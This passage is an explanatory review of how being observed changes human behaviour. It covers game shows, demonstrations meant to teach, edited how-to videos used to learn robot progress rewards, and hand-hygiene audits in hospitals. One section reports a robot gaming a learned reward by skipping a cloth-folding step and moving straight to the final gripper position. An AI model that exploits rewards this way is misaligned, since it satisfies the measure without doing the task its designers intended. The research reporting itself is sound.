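The stage experiments may not have measured concern for reputation. A crowd can make people anxious, and van Dolder cites several studies in which anxious people took fewer risks. Players gambled less, but they might have gambled more if they had mainly wanted to please the audience, since risky games are more fun to watch. They may also have been afraid of looking foolish if they refused a good offer and then lost, which would be a concern for reputation.

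Grimm cites work by Tymula and Whitehair, who found that live observation in a laboratory had no effect on risky choices, so we can't conclude that a live audience matters and a delayed one doesn't. Risky choices may be less sensitive to an audience than choices about fairness. In another experiment in van Dolder's thesis, pictures of eyes on a web page made people behave more kindly towards others but didn't affect decisions that concerned only themselves. So Grimm's result doesn't show that the players on *Golden Balls* were indifferent to what viewers thought of them.

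For a model that learns from video, it matters whether an audience changes behaviour through concern for reputation or through nerves. The public-game formula adds only concern for reputation to the anonymous-game formula. If stage fright makes a player cautious, a model that uses this kind of formula has to attribute the caution to a private dislike of risk or a wish to seem careful. It might then predict that the player will be careful whenever someone could find out about a choice, but Grimm found no change in that situation.

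An experiment could separate the two by putting players on the same stage in front of the same crowd, but hiding their offers, decisions and winnings from everyone watching. If they were still more cautious than players in the laboratory, concern for their reputation for taking risks could hardly be the reason.

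## Experiments on showing a task versus doing it

Unlike a player on *Golden Balls*, who could gain by misleading viewers, someone teaching a task wants the observer to form a true impression. Teachers still behave differently from people working alone, but the difference can improve the observer's inferences.

The example of the cook washing after handling raw chicken comes from Ho and colleagues. They built a mathematical model of this kind of teaching and tested it in two experiments.

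### Choosing a path for what it reveals

The model starts with a person who is just *doing* a task. This person follows the softmax rule, so cheap routes to the goal are the most likely. An observer who assumes this can use Bayes' rule to work back from a route to the reward function behind it. A person who is *showing* the task anticipates what the observer will conclude, and chooses a route accordingly:

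$$P_{\text{showing}}(\text{route} \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid \text{route})^{\alpha}}{\sum_{\text{route}'} P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid \text{route}')^{\alpha}}$$

R is the true reward function, and P_observing is the probability the observer assigns to R after seeing the route. The number α controls how hard the demonstrator tries to be clear. When α is zero, the demonstrator picks a route at random, and when it is very high, they nearly always pick the clearest one.

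The same logic applies to teaching with examples. Someone teaching "even numbers" could give either the examples 2, 2 and 2 or the examples 2, 18 and 202. Both sets fit the concept, but a learner who saw the first would probably think the concept was "the number 2".

Ho and colleagues analyse routes on a grid three squares wide and two high. The person starts in the bottom middle, and the reward is at either X in the top left corner or Y in the top right. The person can reach X by going up and then left, or left and then up. Both routes take two moves, so a person who is just doing the task has no reason to prefer either. But going up first would also make sense for someone heading to Y.

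Suppose, using invented figures, that people who want X take the up-first and left-first routes 48% of the time each. People who want Y sometimes end up at X by mistake, going up first 3% of the time and left first 1% of the time. An observer who starts with even odds gives X a probability of 94% after seeing the up-first route and 98% after the left-first one. With α at 1, the demonstrator barely favours the clearer left-first route, taking it 49% of the time and the up-first route 47%. With α at 20, those figures are 69% and 31%.

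In Experiment 1, people moved around a larger grid with three possible goals. Ho and colleagues recruited 60 participants online and excluded one because of missing data. Some participants earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. For the others, the bonus depended on how well a partner did. The partner would see their moves but didn't know where the reward was.

For two of the goals, one way in was clearer than the other. In three attempts at each, participants who were showing the task took the clearer way 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 times for those who were doing it.

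Participants who were showing the task also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model didn't predict. Ho and colleagues suggest that these participants may have swerved to signal that they were heading directly for it. If so, people communicate through movement in ways the formula doesn't capture.

### Detours over coloured tiles

In Experiment 2, another 60 people (two later excluded) had something harder to teach. They crossed a grid to reach a yellow goal tile. White tiles were always safe, but orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), so there were eight possible reward functions.

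All participants knew which colours were safe. Half simply collected points. The other half also knew that someone would watch their route and then cross a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus.

Participants doing the task took efficient routes. Those showing it took detours through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped between safe tiles of different colours. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those doing it.

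The detours are useful because an efficient route leaves it unclear which colors are dangerous. If someone walks straight to the goal and never touches purple, purple may be dangerous or may just not have been on the way. If they go out of their way to cross orange and cyan but avoid purple, then orange and cyan are probably safe and purple is probably dangerous.

Ho and colleagues then trained a standard IRL algorithm on both sets of routes. The algorithm assumes that people are just doing the task, which was false for the showing group, but it still recovered the true reward function better from that group's routes.

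### Is the tile safe, or does the person like it?

The result depends on what the learner is trying to infer. Suppose someone steps back onto an orange tile twice before finishing, and the learner has to judge whether orange is merely safe or the person enjoys walking on it. When just doing the task, someone who doesn't care about orange would step back 5% of the time, and someone who enjoys it would do so 50% of the time (these figures are also invented). After two such steps, even odds become 100 to 1 in favour of enjoyment.

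This is false by design, since a safe orange tile is worth exactly 0 points. A learner that knew the person was teaching would do better. If a teacher who is indifferent to orange also steps back half the time, the loops don't favour either hypothesis. They are still strong evidence that orange is safe, because hardly anyone would keep returning to a tile that loses them points.

The test of the IRL algorithm couldn't expose this mistake because Ho and colleagues constrained the algorithm to give every tile except the goal a value of zero or less. It could therefore never infer that somebody liked a coloured tile. That was reasonable for this game, but a robot watching someone in a kitchen won't know in advance which actions people enjoy. If a parent ties a shoelace, unties it and ties it again to show a child how, an algorithm without that constraint might infer that the parent likes tying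 shoelaces.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how much people will give up to teach, because people lost no points for extra steps on safe tiles and the two groups earned about the same from their own routes.

### Taking risks to make a point

A follow-up, *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), raised the penalty for showing. Players lost one point for each step and 10 for each red tile. Stepping off a green tile could carry them over the next one. These jumps worked three quarters of the time in some rounds and a quarter of the time in others. Of the 80 participants, 41 had to show a partner which kind of round it was, and they won or lost 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

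Players who were showing the task jumped more often, and more of their jumps risked landing on red. When jumps usually work, a player who tries to clear a red tile loses an average of 2.5 points in penalties, compared with 7.5 when jumps usually fail. So an observer can infer from the attempt that the player expects jumps to work, even if the player lands on red.

The model predicted these risky jumps only when it included an observer who reasons about the player's intentions. An observer who merely counted successful jumps would learn as much from safe ones.

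Here too, the same behaviour helps with one inference and could distort another. The risky jumps would help a learner find out how well green tiles work, but a learner who used them to estimate the player's private taste for risk would overestimate it.

In the follow-up, Ho and colleagues also gave human observers the routes from the coloured-tile game and asked which colours were safe. Seeing a route from someone who was showing the task rather than just doing it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5. Being told that the demonstrator was trying to communicate multiplied the odds by only 1.14, but it raised observers' confidence about as much as the better routes did. In the jumping game, better demonstrations more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, and being told about the demonstrator's intention had no detectable effect.

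So most of the benefit came from what demonstrators did, rather than from observers knowing why they did it. This is encouraging for training models on video, which often has no label showing that someone is teaching.

A learner may also be able to tell from the behaviour, to some extent, whether a demonstrator is trying to communicate. Ho and colleagues simulated an observer who was unsure about this. The probability it assigned to the demonstrator trying to communicate was higher when that was true, on average by 0.09 in the tile game and 0.17 in the jumping game.

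### What a helpful person does for a robot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used theory to reach a similar conclusion about teaching. In their framework, cooperative IRL, a person and a robot share the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. This is why Harriet, the person in their example, gave up 10 cents to show the robot how much she valued staples and paperclips.

We can work out exactly when she should do this. Let a paperclip be worth p dollars and a staple 1 − p. If Harriet makes two staples, the robot makes 90 more, and the total is worth 92(1 − p). If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is worth $51 whatever p is. One of each is therefore better than two staples when

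$$51 > 92(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.446$$

By the same calculation for paperclips, she should make one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between about 44.6 and 55.4 cents. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if a paperclip were worth exactly 50 cents. A robot that assumes she is ignoring it will therefore infer a price of 50 cents, which is usually slightly wrong, but it will still make the batch that suits her.

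Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a map with several rewarding areas. An expert who ignored the learner went straight to the best spot and stayed there, which taught the robot little about the rest of the map. An instructive demonstrator also visited the other good area. Across 500 randomly generated reward functions, the robot did better on every measure after instructive demonstrations.

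They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour when those users know a robot is learning. But the simulated teacher knew which algorithm the robot was using, which real people have to guess, so designers must decide how much skilled teaching to expect from them.

### Mistaking one demonstrator for the other

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when a robot mistakes someone who is just doing a task for someone who is teaching it, or the reverse.

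In one example, a robot has already learned that it may use the pavement and now has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who is just walking uses the grass and the pavement equally often, while someone teaching the robot always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both people use the pavement.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person take the pavement. The table compares the probability it then gives to the grass being allowed with the correct one:

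| Robot's assumption | Robot's estimate | Correct if the person is just walking | Correct if the person is teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just walking | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Teaching | 0% | 33% | 0% |

A robot that doesn't notice that a person is teaching is less certain than it could be, so it might ask a question or keep watching. But if it wrongly assumes the person is teaching, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden and has no reason to check, even though the grass is allowed in a third of such cases.

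Milli and Dragan prove that the second mistake is never the cheaper one, whatever the task, as long as the person and the robot want the same outcome. If U is the payoff they share, then

$$U(\text{teaching}, \text{expects teaching}) \ge U(\text{teaching}, \text{expects doing}) \ge U(\text{doing}, \text{expects doing}) \ge U(\text{doing}, \text{expects teaching})$$

where each pair gives the person's behaviour and then the robot's assumption. The first and last inequalities hold because a robot does best when its assumption is right. The middle one holds because the teacher chooses demonstrations to suit a robot that expects ordinary behaviour, so teaching should help that robot, or at least do no harm.

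This middle step fails for someone who stages a fake rescue, because they gain if a trusting observer reaches the wrong conclusion. Treating everyone as if they were just doing the task is therefore a fairly safe default when some people are secretly teaching, but it can be a bad one when some are performing to persuade.

### Real teachers and the teaching model

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking by having a robot use the routes from the coloured-tile experiment to pick the right reward function out of the eight. As the proof predicts, the robot guessed significantly worse when it wrongly assumed people were teaching than when it wrongly assumed they were not.

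The results were more surprising for people who really were trying to teach. A robot that expected teaching did slightly worse with them than one that expected ordinary behaviour, although the difference wasn't significant. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated demonstrators who followed the teaching model exactly, the robot that expected teaching did better.

One reason is that people vary in whether they teach when they are supposed to. The doing model fit 89.7% of the participants who were doing the task better, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of those who were supposed to be teaching. When 30% of simulated teachers just did the task, the accuracy of the robot that used the teaching model fell by about ten percentage points, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed.

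This doesn't explain everything, because even then the robot that expected teaching was ahead in the simulation. Real teachers must depart from the model in other ways. The unexpected swerves in Experiment 1 suggest what some of these departures could look like.

To remedy this, Milli and Dragan tried a more accurate model of teachers, a mixture of the doing and teaching models. It predicted people's routes far better than either model alone, but it didn't improve the robot's guesses.

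They use an invented dataset to show how a model can be better at predicting demonstrations but worse at inferring goals from them. Nine people each have one of two goals, A or B. Six of them give a demonstration that clearly identifies their goal, and the other three, one with goal A and two with goal B, give the same ambiguous one. Both models start with even odds on the two goals, although goal B is twice as common. Model 1 is the better predictor, giving the nine demonstrations four times the probability that Model 2 does. But it treats the ambiguous demonstration as equally likely under both goals, so it can only guess which goal the person had. Model 2 overestimates how often people with goal B are ambiguous, so it favours B by two to one after an ambiguous demonstration. This matches the data because the overestimate makes up for the incorrect starting odds.

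The same could be true of models trained to predict video. A model could get very good at generating the next second of a cooking lesson without getting better at distinguishing the movements needed to prepare the dish from those meant to teach the pupil.

### People who know that a machine is learning

People in the tile experiments were teaching another person. Recent work on robots suggests that people also adapt to a machine, and that their beliefs about it matter more than its actual behavior.

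*Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In three of them, features such as scripted behaviour or gaze made the robot seem to adapt, although the teaching did not change it. People still exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing for the robot.

The review also covers systems in which people give all their demonstrations first and the robot learns afterwards. Without signs of what the robot has learned, people tend to repeat themselves or stick to safe examples. In one such study, the robot merely moved to a new position between demonstrations, and people then cared more about giving it varied examples. People recording video also lack this feedback, since they can't see what a future model will have trouble learning.

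How well people demonstrate a task depends partly on skill. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, Hou and Eiben (2025) had a simulated robot ask for demonstrations starting close to the goal, then gradually further away. In a study with 26 people, this took less of their time and led to fewer failed attempts than another way of asking. Afterwards, the participants taught better without guidance, including in situations they hadn't seen before.

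Even a skilled teacher needs to know what the learner already knows. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, studied teachers who choose pairs of examples and indicate which is better. A teacher, who knows the answer in advance, can pick a comparison that rules out three quarters of the possibilities, while a learner picking its own can expect to rule out about half at most. In simulations, a learner whose teacher knew exactly what it believed needed about half as many rounds as one that chose its own comparisons.

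The advantage shrank when four teachers took turns without seeing each other's lessons. For example, one family member might teach a robot where a mug goes, and another might teach it the same thing the next day. In an experiment with 101 people, the learner got closer to the true reward function when it told teachers something it had already learned, chosen to correct what they probably believed about it, than when it told them nothing or only summarised its beliefs. People who upload videos don't get this kind of feedback.

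These studies give people a task with a right answer. When the machine is learning how to treat others, people may show it how they think it should behave instead of how they would behave themselves. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) tested this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the split, neither gets anything.

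*Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), an account from the researchers' university, WashU, describes five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 participants each and payouts between $1 and $6. Some participants learned that an AI would be trained on their decisions, and they were more likely to insist on a fair share, even when it cost them money.

A learner could correctly infer from the participants' decisions that they want AI to be fair. But if it used the same decisions to predict which offers they would accept when no AI was learning, it would overestimate how many they would reject.

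The change also persisted after the training ended, which complicates the usual remedy of comparing the same people with and without an observer. If researchers record the unobserved behaviour second, it may still include some behaviour people adopted for the machine, which would make the observer's effect look smaller than it is.

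## Instructional videos and rewards learned from elapsed time

People who know that a robot is learning from them adapt their demonstrations to it. People who make how-to videos also teach, but they edit their videos so that human viewers don't get bored and click away. Editing changes when things happen on screen, which matters because a common way of learning a reward from video uses a frame's time in the video to measure progress on the task.

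### Progress as distance in time

A robot that gets a reward only for finishing a task learns slowly, because at first it almost never finishes. A progress reward gives it credit along the way. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, learn one from videos that nobody has labelled. They show a model two frames from the same video and train it to predict how far apart they are. For frames number u and v in a video of T frames, the right answer is

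$$d_{uv} = \frac{v-u}{T-1}$$

In a video of 101 frames, the change from frame 21 to frame 71 counts as 0.5, and the reverse counts as −0.5. All the training videos show successes, so these reversed pairs are the model's only examples of things getting worse. When Liu and colleagues left them out, the model overrated failed grasps, and the robot's success rate fell sharply on two tasks. The researchers also pick pairs of nearby frames more often than distant ones, because the model will later have to judge very small steps.

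The robot then practises. At each step, its reward is the distance the model predicts between its previous and current camera images. A separate signal indicates when it has succeeded.

Liu and colleagues tested this on ten simulated tasks, such as opening a window, using 100 videos per task made by a scripted program. After 200,000 interactions per task, the robot succeeded almost every time on nine of the ten. On nine tasks, the learned reward also beat the detailed reward the benchmark's designers had written by hand. For three tasks, they combined just one simulated video with 20 videos of people, which worked much better than either source alone.

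The mathematical justification for the method assumes that the demonstrator loses one point for every moment until the task is done and acts optimally. Such a demonstrator takes the fastest route, so the points they still have to lose equal the time remaining. In the terms of inverse reinforcement learning, the method assumes that the demonstrator wants to finish as soon as possible, rather than inferring what they want from the pace of the video. This assumption is reasonable for a scripted program, but less so for someone making a video for viewers.

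Liu and colleagues acknowledge that back-and-forth motion is a problem. In their example, a hand reaches towards a drawer, puts something inside, and moves back, passing the same spot four steps from the end and again one step from the end. The two frames look identical, so a model given only single frames predicts the average, 2.5, for both. Giving it the preceding frames as well would let it distinguish them.

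### An edited cooking video

Suppose somebody makes onion soup in an hour: 12 minutes of chopping, 30 of browning the onions, 15 of simmering and 3 of serving. Before that, they burnt a first pan of onions and had to start again. They edit the footage down to five minutes. The table compares the score each part gets from its position in the video with the share of the hour's cooking that is done:

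| Time in video | On screen | Score from elapsed time | Cooking done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:15 | Finished soup in a bowl | 0–5% | 100% |
| 0:15–1:15 | Chopping at 12 times normal speed | 5–25% | 0–20% |
| 1:15–2:15 | Browning, with most of the wait cut | 25–45% | 20–70% |
| 2:15–3:15 | Simmering, with most of the wait cut | 45–65% | 70–95% |
| 3:15–4:15 | Serving | 65–85% | 95–100% |
| 4:15–5:00 | Request to subscribe | 85–100% | 100% |
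| Cut | Burnt onions | None | Back to 0% |

The video opens with the finished soup, so that shot gets the lowest scores. The soup appears again for the last 15 seconds of serving, with scores of 80–85%. A model that scores one frame at a time, and is trained equally often on both shots, would give the full bowl about 42%. The ladle over the pot a few seconds earlier scores nearly 80%, so the model would penalise a robot for filling the bowl. This would affect TimeRewarder less, because it concentrates on frames that are close together. Adding the preceding frames would also help, as with the drawer, because they would distinguish a bowl that somebody has just filled from one that opens the video.

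The scores for the sped-up chopping are almost right. The video shortens the whole hour to five minutes, a factor of 12, so speeding up the chopping by 12 keeps it in proportion. Its scores are 5 points too high only because of the opening shot.

The cuts do more damage. They leave the steps in order, so moving forward still earns a positive reward, but they change how much. Browning takes half the cooking time and gets a fifth of the scale. Serving takes three minutes and also gets a fifth, so a minute of serving earns ten times as much as a minute of browning. The editor presumably lingered on the serving because people like looking at food, and the learner mistakes their interest for progress. (Cooking time isn't a perfect measure of progress either, since the cook does little while the onions brown, but it is what the method assumes it is measuring.)

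The highest-scoring frames show the cook's face as they ask viewers to subscribe. This may not matter much for a robot rewarded step by step, since its camera will rarely see anyone asking for subscribers. It matters more for methods that use a video's last frame as the goal, because they would measure how similar an image of a pot of soup is to an image of a person talking.

The burnt onions get no score in training because they never appear in the training videos. The model learns that onions go from pale to brown, and black onions look more like brown ones than pale ones, so it might count burning as progress. Playing the video backwards doesn't add an example of burning, since it only shows brown onions turning pale.

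The harm these errors do depends on the robot's other rewards. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding the suitably discounted change in such a score to a task's real reward doesn't alter which behaviour is best. A robot with a reliable signal for "soup served" would therefore learn to serve it eventually, though bad scores could waste much of its practice. Without that signal, the errors become part of the robot's goal.

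### How much of a how-to video shows the task

Miech, Zhukov and colleagues (2019) built *HowTo100M*, the best-known collection of how-to videos, by searching YouTube for "how to" followed by each of 23,611 tasks from the advice site WikiHow. They gathered 1.22 million narrated videos, which shows how common such material is. They dropped videos with fewer than 100 views because these were often poor or amateurish. The same rule would exclude nearly two thirds of a random sample of YouTube videos. Of 100 videos they checked, 71 were instructional, 12 were vlogs and 7 were reviews or advertisements.

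The researchers paired each line of speech with the picture on screen at that moment, hoping the words would describe the action. In 51% of 400 pairs, at least one object or action the speaker mentioned was visible. Common mismatches included requests to subscribe and descriptions of things that happened earlier or later.

*Temporal Alignment Networks for Long-term Video* (Han, Xie and Zisserman, 2022) applied a stricter test to ten hours of these videos. Only 30% of the sentences described anything the video showed, and the rest included greetings and remarks about flavour. Only 15% of all the sentences were well aligned with the picture. Presenters also skip demonstrations that viewers don't need. In an example from *Video-Text Representation Learning via Differentiable Weak Temporal Alignment* (2022), the narrator says to select the correct program, but the video doesn't show this because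 the words are clear enough.

These figures measure speech, so they don't measure how wrong a score based on elapsed time would be. They matter most for models that use the narration as a label. But they suggest that presenters spend much of their time talking to viewers about things other than the action on screen.

Newer training sets use cleaned-up versions of the same videos. *Action100M* (Chen, Kasarla and colleagues, 2026) divides 1.2 million of them into 147 million segments and uses models to describe each one, mainly from the pictures. About 3% of the segments, typically introductions, advertisements and reminders to subscribe, contain no action. "Speak to camera" still appeared so often as an action that Chen and colleagues tried resampling the data to give common actions less weight.

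Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DenseStep2M*, are more selective. They keep about 99,000 videos in which at least 75% of the running time is instructional, and use models to write about 19 steps per video, with corrected times. One step is to "showcase a cat mug that is essential for the recipe". Ge and colleagues present this as a sign that their method captures the presenter's intent, and it probably does. But showing off the mug is a step in making the video, and a robot could cook the dish without it.

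Researchers have found ways to undo some kinds of editing:

- *Look for the Change* (2022) searches a video for an object's initial state, an action and the end state, and requires them to come in that order. It would therefore pass over the opening shot of the soup, provided the finished soup appeared again later.
- *Seeing Fast and Slow* (2026) detects changes in playback speed. Speeding up a video raises the pitch of its sound, which gave the researchers more than 8,000 training labels without any manual work. They suggest using such a detector to calibrate time labels in large datasets.

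Narration can even recover some of the missing waiting time, since the steps that Ge and colleagues extract include durations such as "cook for 2 minutes". The burnt onions are harder to recover, because nothing in the video shows they existed unless the cook mentions them.

### Rewarding motion instead of time

Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, reject distance in time as a measure of value. They point out that people hesitate, get interrupted and do several things at once, and that each delay lowers the value this measure assigns to every frame before it.

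Suppose opening a microwave takes ten seconds, but halfway through the person spends a minute on the phone. If a frame's value is minus the number of seconds until the end, the call lowers the value of the frame just before it from −5 to −65, though the hand is just as close to opening the door. Dividing by the length of the video doesn't solve this, because the call takes up 60 of the 70 seconds and so gets 86% of the progress.

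Verghese and Atkeson instead follow points on the objects that matter, such as the microwave door, and train a model to predict how each point will move next. When the robot tries the task, they compare the predicted motion with the actual motion:

$$r_t = \sum_{\text{points}} \max\big(\cos(\text{angle between predicted and actual motion}),\, 0\big)$$

A point that moves in the predicted direction scores 1, and one that moves sideways or backwards scores 0. A phone call now affects only the frames during the call. The formula also ignores how far a point moves, so sped-up footage should do less harm, and a cut should spoil only the step where it occurs. But the model still takes the elapsed fraction of the clip as an input.

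They trained the model on Ego4D and Epic Kitchens, two research collections recorded with body-worn cameras, and compared it with VIP, an earlier method based on distance in time. In simulation, the two did about equally well at opening a cabinet, and the motion reward did better at opening a microwave. On a real robot arm, each run started from a policy that imitated ten demonstrations, then allowed 100 practice attempts, which took an hour to an hour and a half. The table gives average success rates over three runs:

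| Task | Before practice | After practice with VIP | After practice with motion reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 45% | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| Fold cloth | 45% | 8.3% | 73.3% |
| Wipe counter | 40% | 21.7% | 56.7% |

Practising with VIP's reward made the robot worse at all three tasks. In one attempt, it missed the microwave handle but pulled back anyway. VIP gave it some reward, while the motion reward gave it none because the door hadn't moved. In one cloth-folding run with VIP, the robot learned to skip picking up the first corner and move its gripper straight to the opposite one, where the gripper ends up after a successful fold.

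The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using time, because VIP is a single model for many tasks and measures the distance to a goal image, whereas Verghese and Atkeson trained a separate model for each task. The two mistakes also seem to result less from human hesitation than from training without examples of failure. Measuring motion can also miss progress, such as onions browning in place.

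### Teaching a reward model about failure

Several reward models from 2026 learn from failures as well as successes. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) train a model to score a robot's whole attempt from 1 to 5. Their two data sources are Open X-Embodiment, which supplied only successful demonstrations, and RoboArena, which contains real successes and failures scored by human evaluators.

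Lee and colleagues create more failures by changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a failure if the instruction is changed to cleaning the pot. They also cut successful videos short so the task looks incomplete. The resulting training set has 45,072 examples. On a varied test set, the smaller of their two models was off by 0.85 points on average, compared with 1.45 when they trained it without the artificial failures. When a robot practised opening a drawer using the larger model's scores, its success rate rose from 10% to 80%, close to the 90% it reached with a human judging success.

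*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses more than a million recordings, including robots of 21 kinds, simulations, human videos from sources such as Epic Kitchens, and real failed attempts. It still labels progress in successful demonstrations by elapsed time. Failed attempts need no frame-by-frame progress labels, because the model only has to learn that a successful attempt at the same task is better.

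Their tests show why the lack of failures is easy to overlook. A version trained only on progress labels gave higher scores to later frames of successful videos, with a correlation of 0.93. But when ranking failed, mediocre and successful attempts, its rank correlation with the true order was only 0.31. Training it to compare videos raised this to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64. The correlation for successful videos hardly changed, so a test that used only those videos would have missed the improvement.

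*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) goes further by marking where progress stalls, reverses or recovers in robot recordings. If a robot drops a cup, the next frame is hard to score exactly, but it should clearly score lower than the frame before the drop. After 30 minutes of practice with this reward, real robots succeeded in 60.0% of attempts at three precise insertion tasks, compared with 37.8% using Robometer. The method still uses elapsed time to set the scale for ordinary successful videos.

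Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification*, give credit for actions instead of elapsed time. A completed action earns full credit, and an unsuccessful grasp briefly earns half. If a robot knocks over a block it has already placed, it loses the credit for placing it. Working speed no longer affects the total credit earned.

### Viewers or ordinary variation in pace

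Most of the problems researchers have measured in progress rewards have little to do with people performing for viewers. Verghese and Atkeson's training videos came from people recorded for research, and most of Robometer's data came from robots. Robot recordings can also continue after the task is done, as an instructional video does when it ends with a request to subscribe. Liang and colleagues found that some operators kept recording after the robot had finished, so they had to work out where the task ended. Cooks also do things in different orders. *Leveraging Procedural Knowledge and Task Hierarchies for Efficient Instructional Video Pre-training* (2025) describes one video in which the cook cuts the chicken at the start and another in which the cook cuts it just before cooking.

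Like polished videos, demonstrations collected for research tend to lack failures, because researchers usually want good examples. Lee and colleagues therefore had to produce failures themselves.

A larger dataset averages out ordinary variation between videos, but not a bias that editors share. Suppose 100 people film themselves making the soup without cuts, and the share of time they spend browning onions varies around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average across their videos will probably be within a point or two of 50%. If 100 editors each give browning about a fifth of the screen time, the average will be about 20%. As with the filmed pan, another thousand videos like these would make a learner's estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 50%.

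Xu and colleagues' credit system would have the same weakness if they applied it to edited videos. The credit for each kind of action depends on how long that action usually takes across the dataset. This averages out one person's dawdling, but with edited cooking shows it would measure how long editors usually show each action.

Ordinary variation in pace and the absence of failures are probably most of the problem for reward models trained on robot and research recordings. Editing for viewers could easily matter more for a model that learned from the raw HowTo100M videos. None of these studies measured the difference by training the same reward model on uncut and edited versions of the same cooking sessions.

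## Hospital hand-washing: how much being observed changes behaviour

Hospitals have compared how staff on the same ward behave with and without an observer, a comparison that is missing for edited video. Many hospitals send auditors to watch whether staff clean their hands, and some also have electronic dispensers that count every use, whether or not an auditor is there. Researchers usually call the difference in behaviour the *Hawthorne effect*, another name for reactivity that comes from a factory near Chicago.

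### What happens when an auditor arrives

*Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known comparison. For eight months, a tracking system in two units of a Canadian hospital recorded every use of soap and alcohol rub, along with the location of the hospital's auditors. The auditors wore white coats and carried out twelve unannounced audits, according to *Health-care worker hand hygiene rates increase three-fold when auditors visible* (Medical Xpress, 2014).

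| Dispensers | Uses per dispenser per hour |
|---|---|
| In an auditor's sight | 3.75 |
| Out of sight at the same time | 1.48 |
| One to five minutes before the auditor arrived | 1.50 |
| Same dispensers, the week before | 1.07 |

Staff reacted within minutes. Just before an auditor arrived, they used the dispensers about as often as colleagues elsewhere, and once the auditor was there they used them 2.5 times as often. So it's unlikely that the auditors just came at busy times. Use increased in the hallways, where staff could see the auditor, but didn't change significantly inside patient rooms.

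Dispensers don't record whether somebody should have cleaned their hands, so these rates don't show how often staff followed the rules. Hagel, Reischke and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the Hawthorne Effect in Hand Hygiene Compliance*, came closer to measuring that in an intensive care unit in Jena, Germany. A medical student sat in a four-bed room for two hours at a time and told the nurses she was there to observe hand hygiene. Staff cleaned their hands 21 times an hour while she watched and 8 times an hour during the rest of the shift.

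The student also counted about 11 occasions per patient per hour when World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines call for clean hands, such as before touching a patient. Staff cleaned their hands about 5 times per patient per hour when she was there, or on 45% of occasions, and about twice when she wasn't, or on 18%. Her presence therefore added 1.3 to the log odds of hand-cleaning, compared with the 2 that the camera added in the greasy pan example. The 18% and 1.3 figures assume that these occasions were just as frequent when she was away, which Hagel and colleagues couldn't check.

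The staff in Jena knew that the dispensers were recording them too, but the dispensers couldn't identify who had pressed them, whereas the student could see who had walked past. Being counted anonymously evidently didn't have the same effect as being seen by a person.

### How long it lasts, and who is watching

The effect of being observed fades quickly. In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues studied two transplant wards in Toronto. Staff cleaned their hands about 2.5 times as often in the room nearest the auditor. The increase was smaller further away, and it didn't last more than an hour after the auditor left.

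Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, found an even sharper drop in a German intensive care unit, where hand-cleaning returned to its earlier level as soon as the observer left. Staff followed the guidelines 70% of the time when a trained student observed them and an estimated 53% of the time when nobody did. The true gap may be larger, because Rahe and colleagues reduced the observed rate by 24% to get their estimate, but the average number of cleanings they report fell by a third, from 3.9 to 2.6 per patient per hour. Reducing the observed rate by a third gives an unobserved rate of about 47%.

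The observer's identity also mattered. A well-known hygiene specialist who had monitored the same unit over the years recorded rates of 80% to 85%. Those visits were at other times, so practice on the unit may have changed, but staff might also care more about a specialist's opinion than a student's.

Staff used about the same amount of disinfectant each time whether or not they were observed (2.91 millilitres when observed and 2.81 when not, a difference that wasn't significant). Rahe and colleagues suggest that pressing the lever two or three times had become almost unconscious. A model that learned from video of this unit could get the amount per use about right and still greatly overestimate how often staff use disinfectant.

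### Why there is no standard correction

Estimates of how much being observed changes hand-washing vary too much for a learner to subtract a fixed effect. *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care* (Purssell, Drey and colleagues, 2020) reviewed nine studies that compared routine open audits with another record made at the same time. The effect ranged from −6.9% to 65.3%, according to the published abstract, and differed between wards of the same hospital.

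Zand, Sanaei and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of overtly and covertly observed hand antisepsis adherence*, found that open observation had no overall effect on adherence in nine intensive care units in Iran. Infection-control staff observed openly, while nurses who worked on the units secretly recorded what their colleagues did. Zand and colleagues suggest that the staff were used to frequent checks or had noticed the secret observers.

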